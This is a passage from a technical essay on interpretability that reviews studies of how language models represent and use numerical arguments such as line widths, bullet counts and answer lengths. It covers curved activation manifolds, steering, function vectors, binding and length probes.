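The most detailed evidence that a model computes with such curves comes from Gurnee and colleagues' study of line breaking, which is also the source of the character-count curve described earlier. Many texts in a model's training data have a fixed line width. To continue one, the model has to start a new line whenever the next word wouldn't fit. This constraint takes a number, the line width, as its argument. No instruction gives the width, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines.

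In one of the paper's prompts, lines are at most 50 characters long and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, which leaves 8. The next word, "aluminum", needs 9, including the space before it, so the model should break the line. If the element were tin, the word would need only 4 and would fit.

Haiku first has to count characters, which its input doesn't show because each token arrives as a single unit. Attention heads in the first layer estimate how many tokens have passed since the last line break, multiply by about four characters per token, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the outputs add up to a curve. Five heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads over two layers reach 0.97.

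The width lies on a similar curve in the activations of the line-break tokens. Each of these tokens encodes the length of the line it ended. Gurnee and colleagues didn't establish how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the width.

Next, the model compares the count with the width. An attention head scores each earlier token by taking the dot product of a vector computed from the current token and one computed from that earlier token. It copies more from tokens with higher scores. Some heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, rotate the count curve before taking this dot product.

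A circle again shows why this is useful. Put the count i at angle iθ and the width k at angle kθ. If the head first turns the count forward by εθ, the dot product is

cos((k − i − ε)θ)

This is largest when k − i = ε, that is, when exactly ε characters remain. With ε = 5, the head responds most at character 45 of a 50-character line and at character 95 of a 100-character line. One head can therefore handle any width within the range of the curve.

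A single straight line can't do this. If the count and the width were positions along one direction, their dot product would be proportional to the count times the width. A count of 50 on a 50-character line and a count of 25 on a 100-character line would both give a product of 2,500, although the first line is full and the second has 75 characters left. The straight line would also have to be very long to keep 150 counts distinguishable, which would make some activations far larger than others.

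The real curves twist through more dimensions than a circle does, but the rotation works the same way. Gurnee and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 between the directions for a count and a width in the residual stream. After a boundary head transforms them, the similarity is close to 1 for widths slightly larger than the count.

The output of one such head is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku has several, each with a different offset, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the distances that matter near the end of a line.

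The last step is to check whether the next word fits. The model now represents the number of characters remaining, r, and the length of the likely next word, w, in almost perpendicular subspaces, along curves that bend only moderately. It should break the line when w > r, so if we plot r against w, the straight line w = r separates the places that need a break from those that don't. A flat boundary computed from average activations predicted the true line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, which is the chance that a randomly chosen place with a break scores higher than a randomly chosen place without one.

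### Causal tests and reproductions

Gurnee and colleagues tested the count curve by removing its six-dimensional subspace from an early layer. The model became much worse at predicting line breaks, but its predictions of other tokens hardly changed.

They also changed the count itself. If μ(c) is the average activation at count c, then replacing an activation h from count 42 by

h − μ(42) + μ(c)

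should make the model continue as if it were at character c. This did change whether the model broke the line, and making the change only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough. The edit still adds a vector, but the vector depends on both the old and the new count, so no single vector means "ten characters further".

A third test used the mechanism to predict a mistake. In records of code changes, the string "@@" can mark a place where a line's count should restart. Gurnee and colleagues inserted it into ordinary prose without changing the line's length. Attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break now also attended to "@@", and the model often failed to break the line. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and most of the few that had a larger harmful effect looked like code.

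These tests are convincing for the count and the characters remaining. The account of the final decision is less complete because it doesn't cover words made of several tokens. The method may also be hard to apply to new rules. Gurnee and colleagues began with probes and patching and made little progress, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They found the curves only after a sparse dictionary helped them identify the right quantities.

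T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in open models, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters.

| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best R² for the character count | Layer with the best R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| GPT-2 family | 12.3–19.7% | 0.363 | 6 |

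Pythia-410m did far better than the largest GPT-2, which has more than three times as many parameters, so size isn't what matters most. T-Tech suspects that differences in training data explain the result. In the models that could do the task, the average activations again formed smooth, ordered curves, but three dimensions captured 94% to 98% of their variance, whereas it took six to capture 95% in Haiku. The layers where the count was easiest to read also came later than in Haiku.

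So the curve isn't unique to Anthropic's model, and the reproduction supports the claim about how models represent the count. But T-Tech didn't intervene on the activations, and every document had the same line width, so the reproduction doesn't test the more interesting claim that attention heads rotate the curve to compare the count with a limit that varies.

### Steering along the curve

If the model computes with the curve, then a researcher who moves an activation along it should get better results than one who takes a straight path. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for each correct answer at layer 28 of 32 and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. Then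 they replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points on the way from one day to another, along one of two paths:

straight: h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

curved: h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

Here t runs from 0 to 1, h₀ and h₁ are the average activations for the two days, u₀ and u₁ are their positions along the curve, and s maps a position to the corresponding activation.

On the curved path, the model's answer moved from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. On the straight path, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbors. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that the predicted words sometimes weren't days at all. We would expect this near the center, based on the circle example.

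To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the probabilities that the model normally gives to the possible answers, then computed how far the steered outputs were from it. Lower numbers mean more natural outputs.

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

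The result for ages is the most relevant to numerical limits. The straight path still did much worse, even though ages don't repeat in a cycle and so don't obviously require a curve.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring them to lie on the activation curve. For weekdays, the path they found followed the curve with an R² of 0.77, against 0.42 for a straight path. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24, so the agreement was only partial.

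Both paths have the same endpoints, however, so a straight vector from the average for Monday to the average for Thursday still ends at Thursday. Someone with an average for every value can move directly to the one they want, as Gurnee and colleagues did with character counts. The curve is useful for reaching values that have no average yet, or for scaling a vector to get an intermediate value.

The experiment also moved the answer the model was about to give, rather than an argument it was still using, such as the "four" in the question. Each answer was a single value, whereas a limit on the number of sentences has to shape hundreds of tokens.

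Wurgaft and colleagues got some control over two values at once. They assigned an arbitrary word to each point on a five-by-five grid, then gave a model long sequences of the words visited on random walks. The model's activations formed a curved sheet that matched the grid. Steering along the sheet could change the horizontal position while leaving the vertical one almost unchanged, but steering in a straight line again made the position jump.

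### Inferring a mean and a spread

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which steering one argument can accidentally change another. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, without describing the distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. The model had in effect inferred two arguments from the examples, the mean and the standard deviation, much as Haiku infers a line width.

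The activations for means from 300 to 700 (with a standard deviation of 100) lay along one curve, and those for standard deviations from 20 to 200 (with a mean of 500) lay along another. Linear probes distinguished nine means with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last. But a probe that separated 300 from 350 worked only on nearby pairs of means, and its accuracy fell for pairs further away. The direction for "a higher mean" therefore changes along the curve, which is evidence against the value being encoded as the length of a single vector.

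To steer the mean from 300 to 500, Sarfati and colleagues subtracted the average activation for 300 from the average for 700 and added half the difference. This straight steering had raised the standard deviation well above 100 by the time the mean reached 500, while moving along the fitted curve kept it much closer to 100. They also built a curved path from the probes instead of the average activations, but it kept the standard deviation steady only for means between about 300 and 500.

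Activations on the straight path may still be meaningful. When the numbers in the prompt switched suddenly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predictions quickly shifted to the new mean, but they also became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. So the model produces wide distributions without steering when the evidence is mixed. The straight path may lead to a similar state, which is reasonable in itself but isn't the one the researcher intended.

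### When one direction is enough

A model can also represent values on a curve but not use most of the curve. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The activations for the numbers lay on a curve, but patching them along a single direction was often enough to change which number the model chose.

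An attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, where the two add:

x = f₁(y₁)v₁ + f₂(y₂)v₂

Here y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ are functions that mostly rise with the number. A straight line in this plane separates the cases where the first number is larger from those where the second is. Neurons in one layer compare the numbers within limited ranges and neurons in the next layer combine the results, so the model doesn't simply apply that line.

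These experiments show that changing the positions along v₁ and v₂ is enough to change the answer, but the model might also compute the answer in other ways. The experiments cover only one operation, on numbers with different first digits.

A follow-up by Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, suggests what the rest of the curve is for. They trained a very small attention model to report the largest number so far in a sequence of numbers from 1 to 1,000. For comparing numbers, the most economical arrangement is a ray from the origin, with number i at aᵢp, where p is a fixed direction and aᵢ grows with i. But the model also has to name the winner. If its readout gives each possible answer j the score

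aᵢ(p · Uⱼ)

where Uⱼ is the output vector for j, then the same j wins for every i. The model needs something off the ray to tell the numbers apart. This extra part needn't be curved, since a straight line that misses the origin would also work. Hindupur, Fel and Ba think the curve may instead reflect properties of the data.

In the trained model, one direction held 70% of the variance and encoded the order of the numbers, while the remaining dimensions encoded their identity. To test this, Hindupur, Fel and Ba replaced part of the activation of the second number in a sequence with the corresponding part from a larger number. Patching only the order direction made the model treat the token as larger in 40% of the relevant positions, but changed which number it named in under 1%. Patching only the remaining dimensions changed which number it named in 92% and the order in under 3%. Neither patch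 kept the activation on the original curve.

This shows that a curve can be the sum of parts with separate functions, though only in a model far simpler than any chatbot. It also suggests how the line-breaking and comparison results can both be right. Finding the larger of two numbers requires only their order. Breaking lines requires estimating the number of characters left to within a few, then comparing that estimate with the length of the next word. This comparison is again roughly linear. To follow a limit of "at most 3 sentences", a model might need only the order of the two numbers, because it only has to detect when it has reached the limit.

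### Whether a curve is still linear

Defenders of the linear view can accept nearly all of this. The count curve lies in a flat six-dimensional subspace, boundary heads rotate it with a linear map, and the final decision uses a flat boundary. Such a curve can also be linear in Olah's broader sense, which allows more than one dimension. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah described a feature manifold as something like a continuous collection of one-dimensional features. Researchers interested in one value, such as Thursday or a limit of 3, can still use one direction to probe for it or steer toward it.

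On this reply, the problem with the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is that it is too short. Olah's definition treats a vector's length as only the intensity, so the midpoint means "between Tuesday and Wednesday, but weakly", and lengthening it from 0.22 to 1 would put it back on the circle. Lengthening wouldn't generally work for a curve that twists through six dimensions, because the lengthened midpoint could still miss the curve.

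The broader definition is also testable, because it requires features to combine by addition. Sarfati and colleagues found two curves that didn't. They estimated the activation for each combination of mean and standard deviation by starting from one reference point and adding the shift for the mean and the shift for the standard deviation. The estimates didn't match the real activations. A defender of the definition could answer that the mean and standard deviation describe a single distribution and so aren't separate features, but two arguments of one rule might be related in the same way.

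The larger dispute is over how much of a curve a model uses for a given task, and only interventions can settle it. For rules, a more basic open question is how a model represents a limit that a user sets in an instruction, such as the 3 in "at most 3 sentences". These experiments didn't test such limits. They studied counts that a model kept, values it inferred from examples, numbers it compared, or answers it was about to give.

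## The circuit view: the vector selects a procedure that fetches the argument

If a prompt includes the instruction "use exactly 4 bullet points", the number stays in the prompt while the model answers, so the model may not need a vector that contains it. A circuit here means a set of attention heads and other components that carry out a task together. On the circuit view, the vector only starts the procedure and attention heads fetch the 4, so a search for a "4 bullet points" direction will find only part of the rule.

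### Function vectors

In 2023, Hendel, Geva and Globerson gave a model a few worked examples of a task and saved the activation at the last token before the answer. When they ran a prompt without examples and replaced the activation at the same position with the saved one, the model still did the task. At about the same time, Todd and colleagues traced a similar effect to a small number of attention heads and called the result a function vector.

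Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, explain how to compute one. Suppose the prompt pairs Japan with Tokyo and Chile with Santiago, then asks about Egypt. The researcher averages each head's output at the last token over many such prompts. Next, the researcher shuffles the capitals, so that the examples no longer show what the task is, and sets one head at a time to its average. The head's score is

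P(Cairo | shuffled prompt, head set to its average) − P(Cairo | shuffled prompt)

The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the 20 highest-scoring heads. Adding it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers can make the model name capitals without any valid examples. The vector is averaged over many countries, so it means something like "name the capital" and doesn't contain Egypt or Cairo. The model gets the country from the prompt.

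This works less well for tasks that involve counting. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma 3 models on 14 simple tasks. On 12 of them, vectors taken after more examples worked better. On the other two, which involved counting colors or fruits in short lists, the vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy that 32 examples gave. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to track a state, which one vector at one layer may not capture.

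They also found that a linear probe could identify the task from almost any token after the first example, while vectors that could transfer the task formed almost only at the token just before the answer. When a prompt combined several different tasks, the vector usually started only the first one. A limit on bullet points has to hold for a whole answer, so the counting failures and the failure to start later tasks both suggest that a vector would not store such a limit well.

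### Instructions and examples

Davidson and colleagues extended the method to written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They replaced the shuffled examples with text that had no information about the task, such as an instruction for a different task. Across about 50 tasks, adding the resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts without instructions from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

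But the models mostly used different heads for instructions and examples. Of the top 20 heads for each, only 7 were shared in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. Individual instruction heads also had smaller effects, which suggests that the model spreads this work over more heads. In the OLMo-2 models, instruction vectors became more effective after supervised fine-tuning (SFT, training on model answers) and again after direct preference optimization (DPO, training on which of two answers people prefer).

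So there may be no single vector for "name the capital", let alone for a safety rule. A monitor built from examples of a task could miss the same task when a user describes it in words. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) raises the further possibility that models recognize a task with one set of attention heads and carry it out with another.

### Patching an instruction at two layers

Bigoulaeva and colleagues looked for the representation of the instruction itself, before the model sees what to apply it to. They used OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters because versions of each are available from before instruction training, after SFT and after DPO.

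Their main tasks came in pairs that used the same inputs with different instructions. Given an animal, the model had to name its typical color or say whether it can fly, and given an adjective, it had to produce the comparative or the antonym. They also used four tasks from BigBench, a public benchmark, including counting objects and spotting sarcasm.

Each instruction came before its query, so the activation at the instruction's last token, a full stop or colon, couldn't contain anything about the animal or adjective. Bigoulaeva and colleagues saved this activation at every layer. They then gave the model only a filler token and the query, and overwrote the filler's activation with the saved one at one or two layers. They measured how much this changed the right answer's reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the model ranks the answer first, 1/2 if second, and so on.

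The clearest result was for flying animals in the 1B model before instruction training. Patching layers 4 and 8 together raised the reciprocal rank by 0.17. No single layer was among the ten best settings, and the tenth raised it by 0.05, so the two layers' separate effects add up to at most about 0.10. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call this larger combined effect superadditivity.

The result is less general than claimed. For antonyms in the 1B model after SFT, layer 3 alone scored 0.14, as much as the best pair. For a BigBench task about implied answers in the same model, patching layers 13 and 14 separately raised the answer's raw score by 0.29 and 0.10, but patching them together raised it by only 0.31, less than the sum of 0.39. The significance tests don't support the claim, because test statistics of around −1,000 are what you would get by comparing a share between 0 and 1 with 50 instead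 of 0.5.

Reciprocal rank can also produce superadditivity by itself. Suppose the right answer starts in 20th place and each patch moves it up nine places. One patch takes it to 11th and raises the reciprocal rank by 0.04, while both take it to 2nd and raise it by 0.45. The combined gain is more than five times the sum of the separate gains, even though the patches' effects on rank are additive. Bigoulaeva and colleagues report the same pattern in the raw scores of the 7B models, so the choice of measure probably isn't the whole explanation.

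### Why a linear code can have nonadditive effects

Bigoulaeva and colleagues reworded each instruction 200 times, and a linear probe identified the task from these same instruction activations with over 98% accuracy, even in models without instruction training.

These findings are compatible because the probe measures what an activation contains, while patching measures what later layers do with it. Suppose a patch at layer 4 sets a signal x to 1, a patch at layer 8 sets a signal y to 1, and a later neuron computes

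max(0, x + y − 1)

Either patch alone leaves the neuron at 0, but both together raise it to 1. A linear probe could still recover x and y perfectly. Attention can have the same effect. A head's score for an earlier token is a dot product of two vectors computed from activations, so if one signal affects the first vector and another affects the second, the score can depend on the product of the two signals.

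So superadditivity is compatible with the claim that models represent instructions as directions, but it counts against the stronger claim that the effects of those directions simply add up. As in the earlier example of the two refusal signals, researchers who patch one layer at a time can underestimate each layer's importance.

### Whether the vector selects a circuit

Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced paths through the 1B models, without changing any activations, to see what the models do with an instruction. For a single input, each nonlinear part of the model acts like a fixed matrix, so the output is a sum of contributions along paths from the input tokens through heads and layers. There are far too many paths to list, so they followed each head only to the tokens it attended to most, and kept only the paths that by themselves put the right answer in the model's top 100 tokens.

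The last token of the instruction generally started more of these paths than other tokens. The instruction about flying was an exception. It has a second sentence telling the model to print "yes" or "no", but the full stop after the first sentence started the most paths. The model seems to summarize an instruction as soon as it is complete.

Heads in the earliest layers showed nearly the same activity pattern for most of the instructions, but the patterns in later layers differed. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that a shared early circuit builds the instruction vector, which then acts as the "circuit selector".

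This is plausible, but the evidence for selection is weaker than the evidence that the last token matters. Different tasks have different answers, so we would expect some later heads to differ whether or not the vector selects a procedure. The tasks were also compared only by eye, using heatmaps, because the similarity scores compare two settings of the tracing method, not two tasks. A better test would be to replace only the instruction vector and check whether the later heads switch to the other task's pattern. "State its antonym" also has no argument to fill in, so we can't learn from this experiment where a model would keep one.

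### How attention finds what a rule refers to

The best evidence that a procedure fetches the argument comes from Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*. They gave Llama-70B a list of objects followed by a request such as "find the fruit". An attention head takes the dot product of two vectors, a query from the current token and a key from an earlier token. In a small set of heads, the query at the end of the prompt seemed to encode the test "is this a fruit?"

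Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this by copying the queries of these heads into a prompt that asked for the vehicle in a different list. In 86% of cases, the model named the fruit in the new list instead. When they also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, the model named the unrelated item in 78% of cases. So the queries encode what to look for, and the keys encode what each item is.

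Under 2% of the model's heads do this, but disabling them cut accuracy on these tasks from 100% to 22.5%, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 99.6%. They are different from the heads that supply function vectors. Copying the queries of 79 function-vector heads redirected the model in only 0.2% of cases. The heads that represent the task therefore seem to be separate from the heads that search the prompt, as the circuit view predicts.

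This account is harder to apply to rules because the category "fruit" is itself an argument of the instruction, and the query vector contains it. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" gave a query for either category, with 65% success, as the linear view would predict. A second complication is that the method failed on rhymes, with 4% success, so it handles word meanings much better than word sounds.

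Copying the queries had almost no effect when the question came before the list. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that the model instead marked each item as a match or not while reading it, then picked the match. People usually state a rule before the text it applies to, so a model may check each item against a rule such as "don't mention any of the fruits below" as it reads, leaving little for attention to search for at the end.

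### Binding a value to its slot

To follow "use 4 bullet points and 2 headings", a model has to attach 4 to the bullet points and 2 to the headings. Researchers call this binding. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that models use a shared vector, called a binding ID, to mark tokens that belong together.

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) applies this to boxes and the objects in them. Each box shares an ID with its object. If the text says that two boxes swap contents, the model leaves the original IDs unchanged and applies the swap when it looks up the answer. The IDs may be encoded linearly. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) decoded similar indices with linear probes, and patching activations in the small subspace that held them changed the models' answers.

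*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studies how models retrieve a bound value. In a simplified example, the original prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. A second prompt states that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copy the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the original prompt, just before the model retrieves its answer.

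The new answer depends on what that activation carried:

| What the activation carries | New answer |
| --- | --- |
| A position ("the second pair") | Jam |
| The name in the question ("Ann") | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer's token ("pie") | Pie |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran such tests on nine models with up to 72 billion parameters. Earlier work on short lists had suggested that models rely on position. With 20 groups of words, position controlled the answer near the start and end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behavior in the middle, where many of the errors were answers from neighboring groups. In Gemma-2-2B, a formula that combined all three routes matched the model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A formula that used only position scored 0.44, which is lower than the 0.50 scored by treating every answer as equally likely.

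Their most useful test for the circuit view checks whether an activation holds the answer itself or a pointer to it. They changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the first prompt, and then copied activations from the second prompt into the first. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the activation from just before retrieval, but it did when they copied the one from a layer later, after retrieval. So before retrieval, the activation held a pointer that only worked if "cod" was in the text. If models treat the arguments of rules in the same way, a vector that works in its own prompt may fail in another prompt that doesn't contain the argument.

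Results from open models may not apply to frontier models. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that open models struggle to keep two bindings on one token, while frontier models can overcome this.

Training also affects whether a model separates a slot from its value. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers to continue patterns such as ABA and ABB with arbitrary tokens. To test for a representation of the slot, they subtracted the average activation for tokens in slot A at every layer and added the average for slot B. In models that had seen every token in both slots, this changed the answer to the one that fits the other pattern in 98% of cases.

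The swap almost never worked in models that had always seen each token in the same slot. These models were nearly perfect on ordinary test prompts, but they had memorized which tokens went where. When a small vocabulary made this easy, they failed once the tokens changed places. So a model that reliably follows "use 4 bullet points" in testing may not have a general procedure with a slot for the number.

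### What happens with "use exactly 4 bullet points"

The circuit view suggests that attention binds the number 4 to "bullet points" as the model reads the instruction. By the end of the instruction, the model would have built a vector that means roughly "write a bulleted list and stop at the stated number". When the model finishes a bullet, some attention heads would track how many it has written and others would fetch the 4. Later layers would compare the two numbers and make either another bullet or the end of the list more likely.

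The vector would include "exactly", because that word changes how the model compares the numbers. It might also include a pointer to the 4, but not the 4 itself.

We can test this with a second prompt that asks for 6 bullet points. We would make each change at a middle layer, late enough for information about the number to have reached the instruction's last token.

| Change to the prompt with 6 | If the vector holds the whole rule | If attention fetches the number |
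| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy in the last instruction token's activation from the prompt with 4 | 4 bullet points | 6 bullet points |
| Copy in the activation of the number 4 | 6 bullet points | 4 bullet points |
| Block attention to the number while the model writes | 6 bullet points | A list with no fixed length |

Mixed results are possible. The model might first copy the number to the words "bullet points" and fetch it from there, and then the researchers would have to patch or block those tokens too. Or it might copy the number into the last token and fetch it from there each time. Attention would still fetch the number, but the vector would contain the whole rule.

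If a rule had a condition, the model would have to fetch something besides the argument. A later section describes a patching study of if-then rules that tests what the model does with this extra information.

### Whether one layer is enough in practice

Defenders of the linear view can accept that these circuits exist and still argue that a developer only needs to start them. Davidson and colleagues got most of their gains by adding one vector after one layer, and Stolfo and colleagues steered format and length in the same way. If adding a vector at one layer is enough to start the whole procedure, it may not matter that several layers take part when the model follows a written instruction.

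*SAIF* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this reply. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features that become active when a prompt contains an instruction to translate, summarize or include a keyword. A single feature could barely make the model follow an instruction, so they added about 15 at once. They did this at a single layer, so the intervention still amounted to adding one vector, the sum of the 15.

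Their success was limited. When they placed the instruction after the text, which worked better than placing it before, the model complied fully in 23% of cases and at least partially in 64%. They also chose the argument (French or "Sunday") in advance and built it into the features. This supports the idea of a separate vector for each value, but it doesn't give the developer a "translate into {language}" vector that works for any language.

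The reply is therefore strongest for rules without arguments and for arguments that a developer can list. It is weaker for counting, where the vectors Li and colleagues tested lost over half the benefit of examples. It is also weaker for closing sentences that differ from prompt to prompt, where Stolfo and colleagues had little success. For such rules, it may work better to leave the argument in the prompt and strengthen the model's attention to it, as attention-scaling methods do.

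## Lengths and counts: whether a number can be set by the strength of a vector

The linear view's clearest prediction about rules with arguments concerns numbers. If its boldest version is right, a researcher can set a sentence limit by choosing how strongly to add a single vector. Several studies have found directions that make a model's answers longer or shorter, but a direction that shortens answers may not be able to make them stop after the third sentence.

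### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

Suppose a user asks for facts about Lionel Messi in at most five sentences. The model has written one sentence and is on course to stop after its fourth. The requested limit is five, the count so far is one, and the expected length is four, which leaves three to write.

The requested limit comes from the instruction, and the count comes from the text already written. The expected length needs neither, since a question about a capital city usually gets a shorter answer than a request for an essay, even if nobody mentions length. A probe trained on the lengths of finished answers will find the expected length whether or not the model represents a limit. If every prompt asks for a particular length and the model always obeys, the limit and the expected length are the same number, and we can't tell from the probe which one the model represents.

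### Reading the expected length

Merzouk and colleagues collected answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B) on seven datasets. Five datasets contained ordinary questions, such as math problems and trivia. The other two contained instructions to count up to n or down from n, for n between 0 and 300.

They fitted one linear probe to the activations at the last token of the prompt, to predict how many tokens the answer would have. The baseline was to guess the dataset's median length every time. These are the average errors for Llama, in tokens:

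| Task | Guessing the median | Linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting down from n | 150 | 5 |
| Counting up to n | 150 | 30 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 58 | 44 |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 59 | 42 |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 204 | 117 |

Across the three models, the probe's error on ordinary questions was 57% to 88% of the baseline's. This is a better result than the percentages suggest, because some of the error is unavoidable. When Merzouk and colleagues had Llama answer each GSM8K question ten times, the lengths varied by 30 to 35 tokens around their median, and no probe given only the prompt can predict that variation. But a regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary, without any activations, achieved about half of the probe's improvement over the baseline, so the probe may partly be detecting what kind of question the user asked.

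A second probe read the activations at every token of the answer and predicted how many tokens remained. It beat the median guess in all 20 tested combinations of model and dataset. In 13 of them, it was also more accurate, by more than a token, than subtracting the number of tokens already written from the first probe's estimate. The activations therefore gain information about the remaining length as the model writes.

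If one direction encoded length in general, a probe fitted on one dataset should also work on the others. Probes fitted on ordinary questions beat the median guess on a new dataset in 29 of 44 cases, but probes fitted on counting did so in only 2 of 28. In Llama, even the transferred probes that beat the median guess had 77% to 95% as much error as that guess.

The failures on counting are especially relevant to rules. In both counting tasks, n fixes the length of the answer, yet a Llama probe fitted on counting down had an error of 184 tokens on counting up, compared with 118 for guessing the median. A likely reason is that a model about to count down from 80 is also about to write "80", so the probe can succeed by detecting the next word. Merzouk and colleagues offer the more general explanation that these tasks tie length to a single feature of the prompt, so a probe can predict length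 from any direction correlated with that feature. A probe fitted only on prompts of the form "answer in n sentences" could have the same problem.

In its answers to GSM8K, Qwen3-4B started to correct itself with the word "Wait" 55 times, and the probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens when it did. At comparable positions in other answers, the estimate fell by 0.7. This could mean that the model's activations represent that more work is coming. But "Wait" usually comes before a long remainder, so the probe might just have learned to raise its estimate after that word. The estimates were also poor on these answers. In one example, the estimate jumped from 71 to 277 when about 800 tokens remained.

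### Pushing the expected length up and down

To test whether the probe's direction affects length, Merzouk and colleagues added it to Llama's activations at one layer while the model answered 1,319 GSM8K questions. They tried three of the model's 32 layers. The table gives the typical length of an answer as a multiple of its normal length, with negative strengths meant to shorten it:

| Layer | −8 | −4 | +4 | +8 |
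| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 2.98 |
| 16 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 3.25 | 4.77 |
| 24 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 1.05 | 1.21 |

At layer 24, answer length rose steadily with strength, from 0.65 to 1.21 times normal, and the text stayed fairly natural. At layer 8, a strength of +4 shortened answers instead of lengthening them. At layer 16, the same strength caused 67% of answers to reach the 1,024-token cutoff.

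Even at layer 24, equal steps in strength didn't produce equal steps in length. Going from 0 to 4 added an average of 13 tokens, going from 4 to 8 added 43, and going from 8 to 12 added 458. At strength 12, over half of the answers ran to the cutoff. A researcher who wanted 50 extra tokens would have to find the right strength by trial and error, and would get 50 only on average.

Merzouk and colleagues chose the layer and the range after seeing the results, and they didn't measure whether the steered answers were still correct. They also didn't try random directions of the same size, so we don't know how much of the effect is specific to this direction. Even successful steering doesn't show that the model uses the direction when it isn't being steered.

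Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, studied models trained to reason at length before answering. They used linear probes to predict the number of reasoning tokens from activations just before the reasoning began. In models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the predictions had a correlation of over 0.8 with the actual number. They also sorted math problems into five levels of difficulty and subtracted the average activation for the easiest level from the average for each of the others. At the best layer, the four resulting vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of about 0.99. The vectors were longer for harder problems, roughly in proportion to the extra reasoning tokens that those problems needed.

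This is the closest result to a single vector whose length encodes a number. Adding a multiple of the average vector also lengthened the reasoning, and subtracting one shortened it, without changing the length of the final answer. The vector worked by changing the score of the token that ends the reasoning.

However, the vector could represent difficulty, which later layers could use to determine when to stop, since harder problems need more reasoning. The similarity of 0.99 is also weak evidence of straightness, because all four vectors start from the same average. Comparing the step from level 2 to level 3 with the step from level 4 to level 5 would have been a stricter test. Finally, the model arrived at the amount of reasoning by itself, without being asked for a specific number of tokens such as 2,000.

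*ThinkEdit* (2025) and *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) also use directions that lengthen or shorten reasoning depending on the sign. In both, the researcher chooses a strength rather than a number of tokens.

### The count so far

To stop at a length limit, a model needs some record of how much it has written. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, asked Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 models to summarize sentences and used the models' activations to predict how many tokens they had produced so far. Predictions were usually most accurate when based on the attention output of the second layer, where R² was 0.94 or higher in nearly every test.

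Their regression was a small neural network with 100 hidden units, so the result shows that the count is present in the activations, but not that it is represented linearly. Even a good linear fit wouldn't prove that the representation is linear, because a straight line also fitted the character counts in the line-breaking study, which are represented along a curve.

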